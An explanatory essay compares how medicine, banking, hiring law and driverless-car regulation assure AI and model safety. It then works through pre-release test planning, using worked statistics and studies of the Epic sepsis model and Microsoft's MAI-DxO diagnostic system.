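A field's standard determines what a company has to show, to whom, and when. The maker of a medical AI device has to satisfy a regulator before selling it. Regulators expect banks to keep checking their models and to show examiners the records. Some employers in New York City have to publish a ratio. The developer of a driverless car can write a structured argument that the car is safe enough for the road, although many places do not require one.

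### Medicine: review before sale

Suppose a company develops software that reads brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue. To sell it in the US, the company needs FDA authorisation. It starts by stating the intended use, which might be scans of adult emergency patients from two makes of scanner, with a radiologist still reading every scan. The intended use and the level of risk determine the route to authorisation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted the routes taken by the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024.

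| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | 877 |
| De novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The same, with the most demanding evidence | 2 |

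The other two devices were exempt from 510(k) review.

For a 510(k), the company would typically run the stroke software on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare its sensitivity and specificity with those of the older product. It would not have to follow new patients, because 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one product to the next. Product C can reach the market because it resembles B, and B because it resembled A, even if nobody checked whether A helped patients. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as the comparison.

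The company also keeps a risk management file, usually under ISO 14971, the international standard for device makers. The company lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the software might miss one stroke in ten and leave those scans at the bottom of the queue. If the delay worsens the outcome for one in five of those patients, the software harms 2% of stroke patients (0.1 × 0.2).

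Under ISO 14971, the company should change the design if it can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only for any remaining risk. An alarm for any scan that waits more than 20 minutes might cut the share of missed patients harmed by delay from one in five to one in 50, which would reduce the overall figure to 0.2%. The company then has to check whether the alarm creates new problems, such as more interruptions for radiologists. It can also record concerns from a consultation as hazards in the file. ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer chooses and defends its own.

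The FDA recognises ISO 14971. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a related standard that requires device makers to manage risk throughout production.

### Approving updates in advance

Software changes more often than most devices, and requiring a new submission for every update would slow improvements and repairs. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can get specified future changes approved along with the original product. The plan has three parts, shown here for the stroke software.

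| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model so that it also works with a third make of scanner |
| Method for developing, testing and releasing them | Test on 1,000 scans that played no part in training, and release only if sensitivity is at least 90% on every make of scanner |
| Assessment of their impact | The update helps more hospitals but could make the software worse on the original scanners, so the company retests those too |

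The plan authorises the company to release the retrained version without another marketing submission only if that version passes. Extending the software to children would change its intended use, so this would normally require a new review. The guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan of this kind would prevent some of the arguments over the hospital triage system that its provider retrained every night, because the provider and regulator would have agreed beforehand which changes were allowed. However, the FDA approves the test method in advance and does not review each result before release. A weak test set would therefore let through one weak update after another, so the choice of test data needs as much scrutiny as the original product.

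### How much clinical testing cleared devices have had

Windecker and colleagues found a report of a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%). The documents stated that there had been no such study for 218 devices (24%) and gave no information either way for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective (using existing records), 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and only 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Only 145 studies gave results by sex and 117 by age group, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients would often have no results for that age group.

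Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 devices to a trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

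Both counts can be correct, because a company can test accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial. The figure of 34 is probably too low, since the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any without a link. They acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices through channels closed to the public.

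How much this matters depends on the device. An accuracy study may be enough for software that measures the size of a heart chamber, which a doctor can check by hand. It is not enough for the stroke software, because moving a scan up the queue helps only if someone treats the patient sooner. Recall figures give limited support to the case for more testing. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the difference became uncertain once they adjusted for other features of the devices.

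FDA review covers only software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some programs that make recommendations to clinicians, provided the clinicians can check the basis for those recommendations themselves. The hospital may be the first organisation other than the developer to test these programs.

### Banking: supervision of a process

Banks use models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, how much money to hold in reserve, and which payments look like fraud. US regulators examine how a bank builds, tests and monitors its models, but they do not usually approve each model before the bank uses it. For 15 years the main text was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks.

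SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a validator would first evaluate its conceptual soundness, for instance by asking why it uses a borrower's postcode. In ongoing monitoring, the validator would check whether the model still suited the bank's customers and products. In outcomes analysis, the validator would compare the predicted defaults with the actual ones.

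Back-testing is a common form of outcomes analysis, and it uses a period that played no part in building the model. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect about 200 defaults. If the defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If defaults were independent, a year with 290 of them would be more than six standard deviations above the forecast, too many to attribute to chance. But a recession or the closure of a large local employer can affect thousands of borrowers at once, so the validator has to work out whether the model was faulty or conditions changed. The bank may need to recalibrate the model in either case.

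Back-testing can't show whether a lending model wrongly rejects good borrowers, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Such a model can still have an excellent record on the loans it approves.

SR 11-7 expected banks to assign most validation to people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. It called their work "effective challenge", which it said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Competence is not enough if a validator's bonus depends on launching the model or if managers can ignore the validator. Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year.

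### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three kinds of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but it is looser in several ways.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | Guidance of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
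| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, changes and data require |
| Independence | Validators generally do not build or use the model | Validators need "sufficient independence", and rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |

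Banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for failing to follow the new model risk management guidance, but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the 2011 guidance led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation and documentation. Banks had also complained that examiners applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

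Generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance", according to a footnote in the regulators' text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and explains that such models are new and changing quickly. Other machine learning remains covered. A large bank that predicts defaults with a statistical model should therefore look to the April guidance, but one that uses a language model to read applications and recommend refusals has to rely on its general risk management, even though the technology is riskier and less familiar.

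The OCC partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for its examiners and took its title from the government's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). The framework covers testing, human review and monitoring for rare but serious failures as well as average performance. However, it sets no enforceable requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

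The new definition of model risk matters to borrowers. If a model wrongly refuses a good customer, the customer may lose a house, while the bank loses a little interest. For model development, the guidance recommends listening to the model's users and to business managers, but it doesn't include applicants. Refused applicants have to depend on fair-lending and consumer law.

### When supervisors find a fault and the bank keeps it

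Supervising a process works only if someone makes the bank correct the problems that validators and examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse, it responded to the breach in April 2022 by changing a model's assumptions about its deposits, which did not reduce the risk. Later that year, it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding, and switched to less cautious assumptions.

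Supervisors saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in March 2023. In November 2022 they told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

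The models in this case were not AI, and they were only one cause of the failure. But a better validation report would not have helped much, because the bank's managers and supervisors already knew about serious faults. It is harder to say how often SR 11-7 prevented losses, because examination findings are normally confidential and there is no public record when a bank quietly repairs a model.

### Hiring: a ratio between groups

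US hiring law has a much simpler test. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Women | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The impact ratio is 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67, which is below 0.8, but this does not prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can try to show that the tool measures something the job requires, and the other side can point to an equally good method that excludes fewer women.

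The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, that would happen less than once in a million times. A large employer's tool can also pass despite a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. If a company selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,460 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, although 540 fewer women were selected. The 1978 guidelines allow for both cases by treating the four-fifths figure as a rule of thumb and letting investigators also consider statistical evidence.

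The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks the right people. With a large enough pool, a program that chose applicants by lottery would usually score close to 1. Other fairness measures compare error rates, but calculating them requires data on who was qualified.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory without any intent to discriminate. Applicants can still sue on that basis themselves.

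### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including these ratios, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

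The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help someone who sues. The law also does not require ratios for age or disability, so the results do not show how a tool treats older or disabled applicants.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger gap in who gets interviews. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. With equal numbers of each, about 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is about 0.60. An auditor who used the employer's cut-off would see this larger gap.

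Few employers have published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs, for example because a recruiter can overrule the score. Employers make that judgement themselves and need not publish their reasons, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law.

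Enforcement has done little to settle the question, because the city relies largely on complaints. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Ratios are easy to calculate and compare, but New York has not yet shown that publishing them changes how employers hire.

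### Driving: an argument for safety

A driverless car's developer cannot rely on a short road test, because deaths are too rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving would be enough in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car had exactly that rate, *r*, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death would be approximately

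e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers, testers would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the software would change many times before they finished.

Developers combine road tests with other evidence in a safety case, which *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", into narrower claims that the developer can support with evidence.

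A developer might claim that a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared on dry ground, it needs about 23 metres to stop. Tests showing that it reliably detects pedestrians at 28 metres would support the claim. On a wet road, where braking might fall to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 31 metres and the claim fails. The developer could lower the speed in rain, improve the sensors, or keep the car off wet roads. A reviewer can check and challenge each step of this reasoning, but could not do so with only a single overall score.

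### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists subjects that the developer must address or justify leaving out, such as unusual road users, maintenance, and mistakes in the safety case itself. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once the vehicle is in use. It contains no pass mark or standard road test, so two developers could follow it and accept different levels of risk.

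ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working as designed, or a passenger can misunderstand what the car is able to do. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four groups.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car copes with heavy traffic, as tests confirm | Engineers know that low sun blinds the camera |
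| **Unknown** | The car would cope with a parade, but nobody has checked | The car would misread a person in costume, and nobody has thought of it |

The developer redesigns the car or restricts its use to deal with known hazards, and searches for unknown ones through simulation, test drives and expert analysis. It cannot prove that no unknown hazards remain, so it has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

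In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road. A local resident or a road safety officer could have told the designers that people cross there.

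### Rules for automated vehicles

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves automated driving software before release. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes. States decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing and commercial use.

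Countries that apply UN vehicle rules rely more on approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. A national authority or its technical service examines the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the vehicle. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h. The global regulation that the UN is working on for automated driving systems adds a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its baseline, and the government plans to have the full approval scheme working in 2027.

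A safety case depends on its assumptions. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally safe, but not when someone is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened.

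Software updates can undermine a safety case that was sound when the developer wrote it. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and recording which components it depends on, so that an update cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions. There is little public evidence on whether safety cases reduce crashes, because companies keep most of the detail confidential. Their effect is also hard to isolate, since firms that write better safety cases may also build better cars.

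### What each approach catches, misses and costs

| Approach | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | Poor accuracy, before the product reaches patients | Effects on health that nobody measured, and differences between hospitals | Testing and delay before each new product |
| Supervision of a process | Forecasts that no longer match outcomes | Harm that costs the bank little, and known faults that managers leave alone | Permanent specialist staff and records |
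| Ratio between groups | Large gaps in selection | Unfair rejections spread across groups, and groups that nobody counts | Little for the calculation, but employers need data on applicants' sex and race |
| Safety case | Weak links between the evidence and the claim of safety | Hazards that neither the developer nor the assessor imagined | Extensive engineering work and skilled assessors |

The hiring tool that rejects people with long employment gaps would be hard to catch under any of these approaches. Suppose 15% of women and 5% of men have such a gap, and the tool would select 30% of each group if it ignored gaps. Instead, it wrongly rejects half of the people with gaps whom it would otherwise have selected. It then selects 27.75% of women and 29.25% of men, a ratio of 0.95, which is well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths test requires.

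Review before sale would catch the fault only if the test data included enough applicants with employment gaps and the tester reported their results separately. Outcomes analysis would also be difficult, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In a safety case, someone would have to list employment gaps as a hazard before anyone looked for evidence about them. An applicant who has taken five years off to care for a parent is more likely to think of this hazard than an engineer or an auditor. Once it is listed, the company can easily test for it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the gap and comparing the scores.

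## Measuring performance before release

Once a company has listed employment gaps as a hazard, it knows what to test its hiring tool for, but it still has to decide how many applications to test and which result would stop the release. A test plan records these decisions before anyone sees the results, so nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards.

### Turning a concern into a requirement

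One of the White House's examples is a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to assess how safely people drove. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some wrongly lost their chance of a bonus. If the company had consulted its drivers first and they had predicted this problem, the test plan might have looked like the following.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
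| Intended use | Scoring drivers for a monthly bonus |
| Population | The company's own vans and routes, including night and winter driving |
| Outcome | The system blames the driver for a cut-in that two experienced drivers, watching the video separately, both attribute to the other car |
| Comparison | Supervisors scoring the same videos |
| Pass mark | Wrong blame in at most 1% of cut-ins, and no more often than supervisors |

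If the pass mark allows wrong penalties in 1% of cut-ins, a driver who meets 20 cut-ins a month has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of receiving at least one. If a single penalty costs the driver the bonus, the company should probably aim for closer to 0.05% per cut-in, which would reduce the monthly chance to about 1%.

Some concerns do not fit into such a plan. Measuring error rates cannot resolve a driver's objection to being on camera all day, because the objection is not about errors. Other effects take years to appear, such as new drivers relying on the camera's warnings and never learning to judge distances. The plan should list these concerns as untested, because readers could otherwise assume that a good result resolves them. Developers of AI safety tests often skip this step. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210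 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, and found that only 72 were explicit about the limits of their coverage.

### The rule of three

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

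p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim with 95% confidence that wrong blame occurs in at most 1% of cut-ins, the company needs 300 videos without an error. If it finds one error, it needs about 475. The same rule produces the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a driverless car.

The rule matters most for small groups. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot, including 30 in the language of one community, and none fails. The overall failure rate is then probably below 0.3%, but the rate for that community could still be as high as 10%. If 2,000 of its members used the chatbot once each, about 200 could encounter a failure.

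The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of one question count for much less than 30 different questions.

### The sepsis model's first external validation

External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

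*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the claim on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

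The researchers also asked how much the model added to what doctors already did. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have had to see eight patients to find one with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who rechecked patients at every alert would have had to see 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

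Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and treated the time a clinician intervened as its onset. Wong, Otles and colleagues used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

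Epic objected that the hospital's low threshold would produce more false alarms. It would, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at the low one, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The company also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a model that predicts poorly could still help if it prompts staff to re-examine a patient at the right moment.

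### When the score reflects what staff already suspect

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the first version depended on doctors' suspicions. The researchers calculated the results for 77,582 stays at the same hospital three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
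|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct in a population where 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, so staff could have done as well by picking patients at random. The researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. Some of the drop may instead occur because the model has less data early in a stay. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other hospitals had published benefits from the same model in their own workflows.

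All three rows describe the same model in the same hospital. A supplier could honestly quote 0.87, so a test plan has to specify when a prediction stops being useful.

### What changed in the second version

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the first. In a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before staff suspected sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so label leakage no longer explains most of its performance. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range that outside researchers found.

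False alerts remain a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for a few hours, although they acknowledge that this cannot make the alerts more accurate. It may make them less accurate, because an early false alarm can suppress a later correct alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, silencing for eight hours cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 when the researchers counted every prediction separately. Testers should therefore include the silencing rule in the test.

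The definition of sepsis still affects the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and New Hampshire without showing clinicians the scores. They applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

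The definition Wong and colleagues used also requires an order for antibiotics and a culture. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having sepsis, and the absence of an alert from the model would count as correct.

None of these accuracy figures measures whether patients do better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that 1.21% of patients died after one health system switched on the alerts, compared with the 1.82% researchers expected from earlier data. That is encouraging, but the study was not randomised, so other changes in care could explain some or all of the difference.

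### Base rates in the test data

Positive cases are often scarce, so developers may build a test set in which half of the cases are positive. This gives a precise estimate of sensitivity but overstates the share of alerts that will be correct in use, where positive cases are rarer. For example, if a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 cases, it would be expected to raise 400 correct alerts and 50 false ones if half of the cases are positive, but 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones if only 20 are.

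| | Half of cases positive | 7% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 56 |
| False positives | 50 | 93 |
| Share of flagged cases that are positive | 89% | 38% |

At the 2021 study's sepsis rate of 7%, the developer could get back to 89% only by raising specificity from 90% to about 99.2% without losing sensitivity. A buyer should ask for the base rate in the test data and redo this calculation with the rate among its own patients or applicants.

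### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. Of all the cases it scores at 30% risk, about 30% should turn out positive. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a model tripled every risk, the order of patients, and therefore its AUROC, would stay the same, but its percentages would be badly wrong.

Predicted risks need to be accurate when staff use them to weigh one harm against another. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a needless check, staff should check anyone whose risk is above 10%. If people who score 10% actually have a 3% risk, staff who rely on the scores will check people whose risk is too low to justify it.

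Moving a model to a population with a different base rate can cause exactly this kind of error. The correction uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a model trained on data in which half of the cases were positive scores someone at 30%. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. If only 7% of cases are positive in the new population, the new odds are 0.43 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or 0.032, which is a risk of about 3%.

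Dutta and colleagues warn that a sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they rescaled the scores and compared them with actual outcomes, the calibration error was 0.05 to 0.07 (5 to 7 percentage points), depending on the definition of sepsis. That is large relative to the average risk, which was below 3%. A hospital can use such a score to decide whom to check first, but it should recalibrate the model on its own outcomes before reading the score as a probability.

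### Results by subgroup

Average performance can hide groups for which a system works badly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found that, at three hospitals, the same threshold produced very different results for patients of different ages.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
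| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

The model missed nearly two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for about a third of the older patients without it. There were only 54 sepsis cases among the young patients, so the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. Differences by sex and race were smaller. Wong and colleagues also found no major differences by race or sex beyond those expected from the groups' different rates of sepsis.

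Those results are reassuring only if the records are equally accurate for everyone. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss are recorded as not having it, and the model can look fair because it misses the same patients.

The setting can matter more than demographics. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Much of the higher figure therefore comes from telling people with minor problems apart from the seriously ill, which is little help to a nurse on a ward where everyone is ill.

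The plan should name the subgroups in advance and provide for enough cases from each. It should also specify which errors to compare, because when base rates differ between subgroups, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise both its error rates and the share of its alerts that are correct.

### Foreseeable misuse

The White House also wanted developers to protect people from unintended but foreseeable uses. Its example is a tracking device for finding lost belongings, which stalkers used to follow people. The manufacturer later made the device sound occasionally and added phone alerts to warn people when a tracker was moving with them, but not every phone could receive the alerts.

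A developer could test for this before release by hiding trackers in the bags of consenting volunteers who carry different phones, then measuring how many notice and how long it takes. The pass mark might be that nine in ten find the tracker before they get home, because a stalker would learn their address once they arrived.

Staff can also misuse a system without meaning harm. A recruiter might use a tool designed for job applicants to choose which employees to make redundant, and a nurse might mistake a sepsis score of 60 for a 60% chance of sepsis. Testers can find the nurse's misunderstanding before launch by asking nurses what the score means.

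The rule of three does not work for deliberate misuse, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Three hundred failed attacks therefore do not show that fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed.

### Physicians as a baseline

How useful the White House's human baseline is depends on which humans are chosen. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

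Physicians did much worse without reference materials, getting 22% of the hard cases right, according to Park's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). The system was therefore 3.8 times as accurate as physicians working from memory, but 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported accuracy of up to 85% for an earlier version, more than four times the physicians' rate. The system's score hardly changed between the two announcements, but its advantage looks much smaller against physicians who had reference materials.

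The comparison also left out the specialists and teams who normally handle such cases. A generalist with a textbook is still the right baseline for a rural clinic with one family doctor, but a university hospital should compare the system with its own specialists. Syzov (2026) writes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital should therefore specify the underlying model in its test plan and repeat the test if the supplier changes it.

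Simulated cases are a good way to test reasoning because every physician and system can face the same patient. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, they also let the tester see which questions each one asked and what their tests would have cost. The system's 83% is strong evidence that it can work through a hard case step by step.

Medical journals publish cases because their diagnoses are interesting, so a set of these cases cannot show how often a system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold, or how many needless scans would follow. Real patients also forget symptoms and skip tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

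### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

This problem is harder for AI safety benchmarks, because there is no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis to check a "safe" result against. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they studied (81%) tested only for risks the designers already knew about, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new variants of familiar risks, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. Like the delivery company that never asked its drivers, a developer that relied on these tests could miss problems it had not thought of.

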